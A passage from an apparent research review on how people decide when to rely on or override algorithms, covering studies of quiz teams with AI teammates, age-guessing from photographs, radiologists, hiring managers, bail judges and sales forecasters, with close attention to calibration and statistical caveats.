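People can choose much better than this in other settings. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in teams of up to three, worked with AI teammates built on language models such as GPT-4.1.

On some questions, the AI teammates could buzz in and answer for the team without asking. A wrong answer lost the team points, which players could prevent by muting an AI for the rest of the game. Leaving it unmuted was a form of delegation. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more with their muting decisions than they would have if they had never muted an AI. The teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, although they usually muted an AI later than they should have.

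On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates and decided what to submit. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's 59.4%, and the submitted answers 81.7%. Picking the correct AI answer whenever there was one would have scored only 77.6%, so the players and the AIs clearly complemented each other.

The format probably made it easier for players to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because they had to name an answer, such as a composer, themselves. Someone choosing among ten labels can always pick one that looks plausible. In about half the cases, players had no answer or little confidence in it, and they then took an AI's answer 96% of the time. They could also check an AI's answer against the clues, and the question writers had chosen questions on which people and AI systems would have different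 strengths.

Even so, the players sometimes held on to wrong answers. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Strong teams tended to underuse the AI, as the people who knew most about baseball had underused the rule. One strong team muted its AI teammates so readily that it lost points. With only nine teams, though, the link between skill and underuse of the AI is only suggestive.

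### Do people who overrate themselves rely less on AI?

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested the link with overconfidence directly. The 249 participants answered each multiple-choice logic question, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right on four of the first six questions. After these six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

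| Participants' estimate of their score | Share of disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 72% |
| Correct | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 45% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. But the way they formed the groups would produce some of this pattern even if overconfidence had no effect. As with Kruger and Dunning's graph, low scorers would overestimate themselves more than high scorers even if everyone rated themselves the same. Since the AI was usually right, people who rejected its suggestions for any reason were likely to score badly and be grouped with the overestimators.

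Another of their results fits poorly with overconfidence. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, overestimators kept their own answer only 27% of the time, compared with 67% for underestimators. If overestimators trusted themselves too much, they should have kept their right answers more often than underestimators did. The comparison uses few cases, because the AI gave only two wrong suggestions in six questions, but it suggests that many overestimators were simply struggling with the task.

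Half of the participants then did a short tutorial, which showed them the right answers to four more questions and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions. Some of that fall is probably regression to the mean, since this group included only people who had made an error the first time. On the next six questions, however, participants who had done the tutorial were not significantly more accurate than the others and did not rely on the AI more appropriately. In Sieck and Arkes's study, by contrast, feedback changed both confidence and reliance. One reason for the difference may be that the tutorial showed some participants that they were worse than they had thought and others that they were better.

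Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, asked 240 participants to judge whether respondents to an American survey earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age, education, occupation and working hours. Before starting, participants rated how good they and an AI would be at the task overall. Then, for each of twelve cases, they rated how well suited they and the AI were to judging it, and either delegated it to the AI or judged it themselves. They received no feedback on their choices.

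People who rated their general ability highly also rated themselves highly on individual cases. Giving them information about the data or the AI's performance did not noticeably weaken this link. When participants rated themselves higher on a case than they had in general, they were much less likely to delegate it (−3.07 in log-odds), even though the final answer was slightly less likely to be right (−0.36).

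Keeping the cases they felt suited to did not improve people's results. It should have if these ratings had identified the cases in which people had an advantage, so people seem to have chosen cases by a feeling of competence that did little to predict whether they would do better than the algorithm. However, the study was exploratory, and its ratings are a loose measure of confidence because participants rated how "suited" they were to a case, not the probability that they would be right. They also gave their general ratings on a seven-point agreement scale and their case ratings on a slider from 0% to 100%, so differences between the two may partly reflect how people use the scales.

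### Overconfidence or dislike of algorithms?

People might also keep cases from the algorithm because they distrust it, whatever they think of their own ability. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes lose confidence in it faster than they do in a person who makes mistakes on the same task. They called this algorithm aversion, and it can happen even when the algorithm is more accurate than the person.

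In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result, which they called algorithm appreciation. In several prediction tasks, people preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's. Most of the academics the researchers surveyed had not expected this.

The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people react to an algorithm's mistakes, not whether they dislike algorithms in general. Both findings also come from comparing an algorithm with another person. But someone deciding whether to overrule an algorithm compares it with herself, and she can prefer an algorithm to a stranger and still trust her own judgement more than either.

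Offering people equally accurate help from an algorithm and from another person could separate overconfidence from aversion to algorithms. An overconfident person would reject both too often, while someone averse to algorithms would reject mainly the algorithm's help. Fügener and colleagues did not let participants delegate to another person, so their claim that aversion played no part rests on less direct evidence.

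Some of that evidence is good. How much people delegated closely followed how certain they were, and those who only received advice delegated as many images as those under the enforced rule. Someone who disliked the algorithm would have no reason to follow the advice. Participants in Spitzer and Holstein's experiment did not seem hostile to AI either. Without extra information, they rated the AI about 10 points higher on individual cases than in general. Dislike of machines also can't explain why people ignored the baseball rule, because they could apply it themselves by looking at the standings.

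But the first two experiments by Fügener and colleagues could not test for the kind of aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe, because participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In a third experiment, with 289 people in 2021, half of the participants saw their own answer, the algorithm's answer and the right answer after each image. They delegated 12.4% of the images, compared with 12.0% for those who received no feedback, so seeing the algorithm's mistakes did not seem to make them delegate less.

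That result is weaker than it looks. In both groups, at least half of the participants delegated no more than one image in 100, so delegation could not fall much further. Participants were right only about 54% of the time even with the algorithm's help, far less often than those in the earlier experiments. Most could have earned more by delegating every image. Some may have been overconfident or reluctant to use the algorithm, and others may not have been paying much attention.

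Some people in the second experiment's enforced-rule group may also have been reluctant to let the computer decide, even when they had doubts. On the harder images, the group's average certainty was about 3.2 out of 4, compared with 2.8 for people who could delegate freely. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some participants may have claimed to be certain so that the computer would not take the image away. If so, their ratings overstated their confidence.

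## Do people who know their own limits gain more from an algorithm?

People who judge their own accuracy well seem to gain somewhat more from an algorithm than equally skilled people who judge it badly. The best evidence is *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin and colleagues, working paper 2024, published in *Management Science* 2026), an experiment in which people guessed ages from photographs. A reanalysis of radiologists' diagnoses suggests the same thing, but is weaker evidence. People who gain more from an algorithm don't necessarily beat it, and most people who had the AI's help in the photograph experiment would have done better by copying it.

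### Guessing ages from photographs

Caplin and colleagues recruited 732 people in the United States through an online platform. Each saw 160 photographs, half showing people aged 16 to 19 and half showing people aged 23 to 26, and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. Participants never learned the right answers. For half of the photographs, 493 randomly chosen participants saw an AI's probability before giving their own. The AI was an image-recognition model from 2018. Its probabilities were well calibrated on these photographs, and the researchers told participants so.

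The AI group saw the AI's probabilities for one set of 80 photographs and judged the other 80 without them. The researchers used the second set to measure each person's ability (the share of photographs judged correctly) and calibration (how close the person's net confidence was to zero). They compared the AI group with the control group on the first set. If they had used one set for both purposes, anyone who was unlucky on it would have looked unskilled and seemed to improve a lot with the AI's help.

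The separation is not quite complete. The AI group judged only 20 photographs before hearing about the AI. Before they judged the other 60 photographs used to measure their ability and calibration, they had seen the AI's probabilities for at least 40 different ones. This may have changed their confidence in their own answers.

People working alone were right on 65.5% of the photographs. Of these people, 79.5% were overconfident, and the whole group's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. That gap depends partly on the choice of photographs, because the researchers had removed those that nearly everyone got right, and people are usually most overconfident on hard questions. The AI was right on about 76% of the photographs, which would have put it in the top 6% of people working alone. Its help raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points.

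### Who gained most

To find out who benefited, Caplin and colleagues fitted an equation to the scores. Ability and calibration are in standard deviations from the average, and "AI" is 1 for people who had the AI's help and 0 for the others. With their estimates filled in, a person's expected accuracy in percent is:

accuracy = 65.99 + 3.96 × ability + 0.19 × calibration + AI × (6.16 − 2.16 × ability + 1.35 × calibration)

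The last bracket is the gain from the AI. It shrinks by about 2.2 points for each standard deviation increase in ability and grows by about 1.4 points, roughly a fifth of the average gain, for each standard deviation increase in calibration. The calibration estimate is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.4 points.

The next table shows the equation's results for four invented people. Each person is one standard deviation above or below average in ability, and one above or below average in calibration. The last column compares each result with the AI's own accuracy of 76.2%, calculated from the researchers' counts.

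| Person | Alone | With AI | Gain | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, good calibration | 62.2% | 71.9% | +9.7 | −4.3 |
| Low ability, poor calibration | 61.8% | 68.8% | +7.0 | −7.4 |
| High ability, good calibration | 70.1% | 75.5% | +5.4 | −0.7 |
| High ability, poor calibration | 69.8% | 72.4% | +2.6 | −3.8 |

People with low ability have the most to gain because the AI is right much more often than they are. The first person would gain 14 percentage points by copying the AI on every photograph, while the third would gain only 6. But people gain only if they let the AI change their answers. Someone who is right 62% of the time and knows it has good reason to defer to an AI that is right 76% of the time. Someone with the same ability who thinks she is right 80% of the time will often keep her own answer. In the table, the two well-calibrated people get 69%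 and 89% of the gain they would have got from always copying the AI, while the two poorly calibrated people get 49% and 41%.

None of the four does better than the AI alone. The person who gains most still finishes more than four points behind it, and the person who comes closest gains much less. A manager deciding whom to give an AI assistant might therefore choose different people than one deciding whose overrides to trust.

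### Which photographs people lost on

The average gain of about 6 or 7 points combines a larger gain on photographs that the AI judged correctly with a loss on those it got wrong. Caplin and colleagues separate the two in an appendix to the published version. The figures below are for people of average ability and confidence.

| | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (76% of photographs) | 70% | 84% |
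| AI wrong (24% of photographs) | 53% | 36% |

For every 100 photographs, people with the AI's help gained about 10 right answers and lost about 4. Their final answers differed from the AI's on about 21 photographs, and they were right on only about 40% of those. They needed to be right on half to match the AI, so on average their accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower than the AI's.

Of the people with assistance, 68% did worse than they would have by copying the AI. The other 32% did not necessarily have a real advantage over it, because a person's score on 80 photographs can easily be 4 percentage points too high or too low by luck. Even if everyone's true accuracy with assistance were 4 points below the AI's, about a fifth would match or beat it by chance.

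One would expect overconfident people to reject too many of the AI's right answers, and underconfident people to accept too many of its wrong ones. There was good evidence for the first prediction. On photographs that the AI judged correctly, people gained 2.5 points less from it for each additional standard deviation of net confidence. On photographs that it got wrong, more confident people lost 1.9 points less, but this difference could be due to chance.

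Since the AI was right about three times as often as it was wrong, these two figures combine to a loss of about 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extra confidence. This is almost as large as the benefit of calibration, which raises doubt about whether calibration itself produced that benefit. Most participants were overconfident, so those who counted as well calibrated were mostly those with the least excess confidence. Because the AI was better than nearly everyone, lower confidence would help even when it was unwarranted. The well-calibrated participants may have gained more simply because they were less confident and deferred more often.

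Caplin and colleagues found no difference between the effects of overconfidence and underconfidence, but they had too few underconfident participants to test this well. A better test would use an AI that is worse than many of the participants. Underconfident people would then do worse by deferring to it, and only people who judged themselves accurately would know when to keep their own answers.

### Could the effect of calibration be an error of measurement?

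An ability score based on 80 photographs depends a good deal on luck, which could make calibration look more important than it is. Suppose two people each judge 52 of the 80 photographs (65%) correctly, but one has an average confidence of 80% and the other 70%. If more confident people tend to be more able, the more confident person was probably a little unlucky and is better than her score. She then has less to gain from the AI, and she also counts as worse calibrated, so poor calibration would appear to have reduced her gain.

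Caplin and colleagues give reasons to doubt this explanation. Among people who never saw the AI's answers, calibration did not predict accuracy on the first set of photographs (the one used to compare the groups) once ability was held constant. If more confident people were better than their scores suggested, they should have done better on that set too. The researchers also split the 80 photographs that measured ability and calibration into random halves and used each half to correct for luck in the other. With this correction, repeated over 10,000 splits, the estimated benefit of calibration rose from 1.4 to 1.8 points. The benefit also remained when they used other measures of ability and calibration.

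These checks make it fairly likely that better-calibrated people gained more in this experiment, but they cannot show that calibration caused the larger gain. Well-calibrated people may, for example, have paid more attention to the probabilities on the screen, their own and the AI's. Adding a short intelligence test to the equation hardly changed the result, but such a test would not pick up differences in attention.

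### What if everyone were perfectly calibrated?

Caplin and colleagues also estimated how much AI assistance reduces inequality between people. They compared people at the 75th and 25th percentiles of predicted accuracy. AI assistance reduced the gap between them by 34%, from 5.84 points to 3.86. The researchers then used their equation to predict the scores if everyone were perfectly calibrated. The gap without the AI hardly changed, at 5.80 points, but the gap with the AI fell to 2.30 points, 61% smaller than the original 5.84.

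Low-ability participants were also among the worst calibrated, so they had the most room to improve their self-assessment. Once everyone has the same calibration, predicted scores differ only by ability. In the equation, each standard deviation of ability adds about 4 points to the predicted score without the AI but only 1.8 points with it.

The 61% is a projection, since the researchers measured calibration but did not change it. If well-calibrated people benefited because they were more attentive, teaching others to state accurate probabilities might not help them much. The equation also assumes that each point of miscalibration has the same effect, which is unlikely. If the AI is right 76% of the time, someone who is right 62% of the time but 90% confident might gain nothing by lowering her confidence to 80%, because she would still trust herself more than the AI, but she would gain a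 lot by lowering it from 80% to 70%. The gaps also come from predicted scores, which vary less than people's real scores because the equation leaves out luck and every trait other than ability and calibration.

Even if the projection is right, a smaller gap between people doesn't mean they add anything to the AI. If everyone had just copied the AI, the gap would have disappeared and their average accuracy would have been higher.

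### Radiologists with a better algorithm

The people guessing ages had only the photograph, which the AI had too, but doctors often have information that an algorithm lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how 227 professional radiologists used an algorithm whose only input was the patient's chest X-ray. The radiologists always had the X-ray, and in some conditions they also had the patient's clinical history, the algorithm's predictions, or both. They estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

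The 324 patients were real past cases from Stanford. Many of the abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case and averaged their probabilities. They counted an abnormality as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could be wrong.

The algorithm distinguished patients with and without the abnormalities better than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, reducing the average distance between the two by about 18%. Yet their estimates were no closer to the panel's verdict on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

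The average effect was zero because gains on some patients offset losses on others. Confident predictions that an abnormality was absent helped radiologists, while uncertain predictions hurt them. Predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain themselves, and hurt those who were already confident that the abnormality was absent. A radiologist who correctly combined the prediction with her own judgment would ignore it when it was uninformative, so having it should never have made her worse on average. The radiologists must therefore have made mistakes in combining the two.

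### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To identify these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists changed their minds. The model uses odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In the version that fits best:

odds after seeing the prediction = (strength of the algorithm's evidence)^0.26 × (odds before)^0.88

If radiologists reasoned correctly, both exponents would be 1. The exponent of 0.26 means that they gave the algorithm's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. This limits the benefit from a good prediction but cannot by itself explain why predictions did harm, because a person who adjusts too little still adjusts in the right direction.

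The harm came from a second mistake, a form of correlation neglect that the researchers call signal dependence neglect. Radiologists treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had already seen. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow puts the probability at 20%, and the algorithm puts it at 40%. If the prediction were independent evidence, it would be strong support, because odds of 0.4/0.6 are six times the odds for an average patient. By the formula, her new odds are 6^0.26 × 0.25^0.88, or about 0.47, and her estimate rises from 20% to 32%.

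But the algorithm may be responding to the same shadow, which she has already considered. If it usually gives much more than 40% when such a shadow is a real abnormality, a prediction of only 40% is evidence against an abnormality, and she should lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that treating the evidence as independent would move radiologists' estimates in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments. In those assessments, seeing the prediction increased their average error by about 4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while correct reasoning would have reduced it by about 8.

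The researchers inferred these mistakes from the pattern of the radiologists' answers, and they had not preregistered the model. But it explains why uncertain predictions did harm, which the model with automation neglect alone could not.

Knowing one's own limits would not be enough to prevent the second mistake, because a radiologist may know exactly how often she is right and still count the same shadow twice. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the abnormalities were really present, the pattern of gains and losses stayed much the same. But this adjustment corrects only the numbers the radiologists gave, so it cannot show how they would have behaved if they had known how well calibrated they were.

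Because of these mistakes, the best arrangement the researchers found usually had either a radiologist or the algorithm decide a case alone. For cloudy areas in the lungs, they used the algorithm's prediction to choose who should handle each case, weighing the cost of a radiologist's time against the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the algorithm should decide nearly every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the prediction. People do not have to judge their own ability for this to work, just as they did not when Fügener and colleagues let an algorithm delegate images.

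### Does skill predict who benefits?

Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of the radiologists improved with the algorithm's help. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for traits that would identify those who improved, using the answers of 140 of the radiologists on 15 types of abnormality.

The researchers found no reliable way to predict which radiologists would benefit. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited, separately or together. When they used all three to divide the radiologists into groups expected to gain more and less, both groups reduced their error by less than a tenth of a point on a scale of 0 to 100.

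Skill was no better at predicting who would gain from the algorithm. Radiologists who made larger errors on their own did not consistently gain more, and those who were better without the algorithm generally remained better with it. Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on different patients. When they used the same patients for both, less skilled radiologists appeared to gain far more, and the result was highly statistically significant. This apparent pattern was regression to the mean, as in the famous graph of low scorers who overrate themselves.

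The quality of the algorithm's predictions mattered more than these traits. When a prediction was within 20 points of the experts' probability, seeing it reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was very rare, their error rose by 17 points. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists struggled to tell good predictions from bad ones. They did not test whether radiologists who knew their own accuracy were better at telling them apart.

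### Calibration among the radiologists

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) applied the measures from the photograph experiment to all 227 radiologists in Collab-CXR, the public record of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. He treated each probability above 50% as a diagnosis that the abnormality was present and counted the diagnosis as right if it matched the panel's. For each patient, he measured a radiologist's ability and calibration from her unassisted diagnoses of all her other patients. The results below are from a version dated November 2026.

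On average, the radiologists got 90.09% of diagnoses right without the algorithm and 90.61% with it, a gain of 0.52 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues found no average gain, but they mainly studied two broad types of abnormality and the error in the radiologists' probability estimates. Martin counted right and wrong diagnoses across 15 types.

Among radiologists of equal accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more from the algorithm (p = 0.026). Among equally calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 points less (p = 0.005). Both differences were in the same direction in the photograph experiment.

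Calibration did not predict benefit when accuracy was left out of the equation (its coefficient was −0.009). Accurate radiologists were usually also well calibrated, so the opposing effects of the two traits offset each other when only one is measured. Martin's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration. A radiologist who is one standard deviation more accurate than average has 0.69 points less to gain, but she is typically also about 0.7 standard deviations better calibrated, which adds back about 0.35 points. The net loss of about 0.34 points is close to Martin's estimate for accuracy alone, which was not quite significant (p = 0.052). This may partly explain why Yu and colleagues found no reliable link between skill and benefit. It also means that a hospital could not identify the radiologists who would benefit most if it tested only their calibration.

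The effect is small in absolute terms. With 15 diagnoses per patient, 0.49 points amounts to one more correct diagnosis for every 13 or 14 patients. It is large relative to the average gain of 0.52 points. But it measures improvement over a radiologist's own unassisted accuracy, so a radiologist could improve more than all her colleagues and still be less accurate than the algorithm.

Martin repeated the analysis in many ways. In every version, better calibration went with a larger gain, but in several the result was no longer significant.

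| Version of the analysis | Effect of one standard deviation (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, 227 radiologists | 0.49 | 0.026 |
| Only radiologists who saw the same patients with and without AI (68) | 0.52 | 0.013 |
| Correct diagnosis set by other radiologists in the experiment | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Every radiologist counts equally | 0.50 | 0.054 |
| Net confidence instead of calibration | −0.34 | 0.121 |
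| Ten-bin calibration error | 0.36 | 0.238 |
| Subsample of 140 radiologists | 0.34 | 0.246 |

The ten-bin check is the most troubling. Martin's main measure lets overconfidence about some diagnoses cancel out underconfidence about others. The ten-bin version sorts the stated probabilities into ten ranges and compares each range with how often the abnormality was present. This is closer to what calibration means, so a real effect of self-knowledge should still appear with it. But it tests the stated probability of disease, which is not quite the same as a radiologist's confidence that her diagnosis is right.

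The loss of significance in the subsample is less surprising, because the subsample has far fewer radiologists. Martin used a list supplied with Yu and colleagues' analysis files, but could not confirm that it matched their sample exactly. The net confidence check slightly supports his interpretation. If modesty were all that mattered, net confidence should have predicted the gains at least as well as calibration did, but it predicted them somewhat less well.

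Luck in the ability scores is harder to rule out here than in the photograph experiment. If more confident radiologists are a little better than their measured accuracy suggests, they have less to gain from the algorithm and also look worse calibrated than they are. In the photograph experiment, Caplin and colleagues could check for this using people who never saw the AI's answers, but all the radiologists worked with the algorithm at some point. Leaving out the patient under study, as Martin did, prevents regression to the mean but does not remove this problem.

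Martin discloses that he also helped carry out the photograph experiment. He did not preregister the analysis, and the data were already available when he chose how to define calibration, weight the radiologists and set the correct diagnosis. There were many reasonable ways to make these choices, and the p-value is 0.026, so the result depends on them more than one would like.

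## Do professionals' overrides beat the algorithm in practice?

Whether overrides beat the algorithm depends on the profession. Most of the bail judges researchers have studied do worse than the algorithm when they override it, but company planners often improve a sales forecast when they make large changes to it.

The radiologists in the controlled experiment diagnosed past patients, so nobody's treatment depended on their answers. When people override algorithms at work, more is at stake, and they often have information the algorithm lacks. But workplace data are harder to interpret, because researchers usually can't see what would have happened without the override. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime.

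### Hiring against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered a long online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green (best), yellow or red. The firms encouraged their HR managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

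Half of the workers who left these firms did so within 99 days, and the firms had usually paid for several weeks of training. Hoffman and colleagues therefore judged managers mainly by how long their recruits stayed. Recruits the test rated green stayed 11% longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 20% longer than those rated red. After the firms introduced the test, new recruits stayed about 25% longer than before.

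To identify overrides, the researchers looked at all the applicants a manager was considering at one location in one month. They counted an exception for every pair in which the manager hired the lower-rated applicant and not the higher-rated one. They then divided by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made:

exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible

Suppose five greens and five yellows apply for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. That yellow got a job ahead of two greens, which counts as two exceptions. The maximum is 20, which would happen if the manager hired four yellows and no greens, so the exception rate is 2 out of 20, or 10%.

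The managers' average exception rate was 22%. A manager who ignored the test and hired at random would have a rate of about 32% in a pool with the average mix of ratings and the average share of applicants hired, so these managers followed the test only loosely. The standard deviation across managers was 10 percentage points, so a manager one standard deviation above the average made about as many exceptions as someone hiring at random.

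Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, each standard deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with recruits staying 6% to 7% less time. Locations where managers made many exceptions also gained less from the test. Introducing it lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

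Hoffman and colleagues could not observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed. But managers sometimes passed over applicants one month and hired them later, which allows a partial comparison. Greens who had been passed over stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds was stronger, since greens stayed 14% longer, and yellows 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. This comparison may make the test look better than it is, because passed-over applicants who are hired later are probably better than those who are never hired.

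The researchers also could not see who was offered a job. If a green turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow, the hire looks like an exception in the data, even though the manager followed the test. But the results were similar in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of greens willing to accept.

At the six firms that recorded each worker's hourly output, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people. This suggests that they were not accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

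Managers who made more exceptions hired worse people, so at least some of the exceptions must have come from mistakes or favouritism. If managers had overridden the test only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. This does not mean that every exception did harm, or that the firms should have banned them, because managers who made few exceptions may have chosen them well. The data also can't separate mistakes from favouritism. The researchers' model uses one term for both liking an applicant for reasons that don't matter to the firm and being overconfident about reading people in interviews.

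### Bail judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would miss a court date or get arrested again. An algorithm adds up points for things such as age and past convictions, and recommends detaining the roughly 16% of defendants most likely to be arrested again. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

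A judge who overrides the algorithm may agree with it about who is riskier but be stricter or more lenient. To remove this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. They agree on 70 of those releases, so each releases ten people the other would detain. If three of the judge's ten commit misconduct and only one of the algorithm's ten would have, her choices lead to two more cases of misconduct with the same number of people in jail. She beats the algorithm only if the ten she releases commit less misconduct than the ten she detains in their place would have.

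Nobody can observe how those ten would have behaved, so the researchers estimated it. Because the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, and their records show how low-scoring defendants behave when almost all of them go free. To estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below a given score went free, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, and extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if judges released everyone, and 13.8% if they released only the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing.

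By this method, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

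It seems odd that a judge could do worse than chance, but it follows from the averages. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. For the rate among all defendants to be 14.7%, the people whom the judges detained would have needed a rate of only about 9%:

0.83 × 15.9% + 0.17 × 8.8% ≈ 14.7%

On these figures, the judges detained people who were less risky than the ones they released. But the 9% is very imprecise, because a one-point error in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released, but the number of people committing misconduct would have risen from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

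The comparison with the algorithm does not depend much on how far the researchers extended the trend lines. When they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumption about the remaining defendants that most favoured the judges, at least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Other goals that the researchers could measure don't explain the result either. Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about preventing violence than about missed court dates, and 91% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges who did better than the algorithm on misconduct also tended to do better on racial fairness, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the others were accepting more misconduct to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

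### The judges who did better

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify which ones, so the researchers divided the judges into a weaker group, each at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group of everyone else. The stronger group is therefore larger than the 10% and probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. Overall, the stronger group reduced the misconduct rate by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the weaker group raised it by 3.5 points.

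Luck alone does not explain these differences. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge's performance in the earlier half predicted her performance in the later one, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

The stronger and weaker judges did not differ significantly in how often they overrode the algorithm, or in experience, sex, race, political party, legal training or previous work as a prosecutor. The only clear difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. With eight characteristics tested, one result of this strength could easily occur by chance.

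Angelova and colleagues argue that the stronger judges made better use of private information. The judges received a report on each defendant that included facts the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warnings from the court officer who prepared it. To test how much these facts mattered, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from only the facts the algorithm had. If the judges had followed these predictions, the two groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rates, both slightly worse than the algorithm's. The stronger judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted ones, and the weaker judges' led to more.

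The difference between the two groups therefore came from something outside the algorithm's data. But this was bound to follow once both groups turned out to use the algorithm's facts alike, because the researchers had grouped the judges by their results. Adding the extra facts from the reports to the model explained almost none of the stronger judges' advantage, although the judges usually made up their minds from the report before the hearing. So the study gives good reason to think that some judges have useful knowledge that the algorithm lacks, but it doesn't identify what that knowledge is.

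There is more direct evidence that the weaker judges reacted to the wrong things. They were much less likely than the stronger judges to release defendants with no telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither fact is much of a guide to risk. They also gave less weight to the court officer's warnings, which do predict misconduct.

The researchers then looked at what happened after a judge handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial. This says almost nothing about the next defendants, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet over the next four shifts, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer defendants, while the stronger judges hardly changed. (The standard errors are large enough that the difference between the two groups could still be chance.)

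Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding on money bail, and less to demographic facts, especially race.

The stronger judges' advantage may have come partly from the conditions they set for release, rather than from their choice of whom to release. They were 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol. If such conditions prevent misconduct, a judge who uses them will look better at predicting risk than she is.

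### Adjusting sales forecasts

In many companies, a computer system forecasts the demand for each product and a planner then adjusts the forecast, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances such as a promotion. Because the forecast is a number, an adjustment can help or hurt by different amounts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies with actual sales.

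Not knowing what would have happened under the other decision is much less of a problem in sales forecasting than in hiring or bail. The company keeps the system's original forecast, so researchers can compare both that and the adjusted forecast with actual sales. The comparison can still mislead if the forecast itself changes sales. For example, a company that forecasts too low may run out of stock, and the lost sales will then make the low forecast look accurate.

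An adjustment can be in the right direction and still make the forecast worse. If the system forecasts *F* and actual sales are *A*, an upward adjustment of *d* reduces the error only if:

0 < *d* < 2(*A* − *F*)

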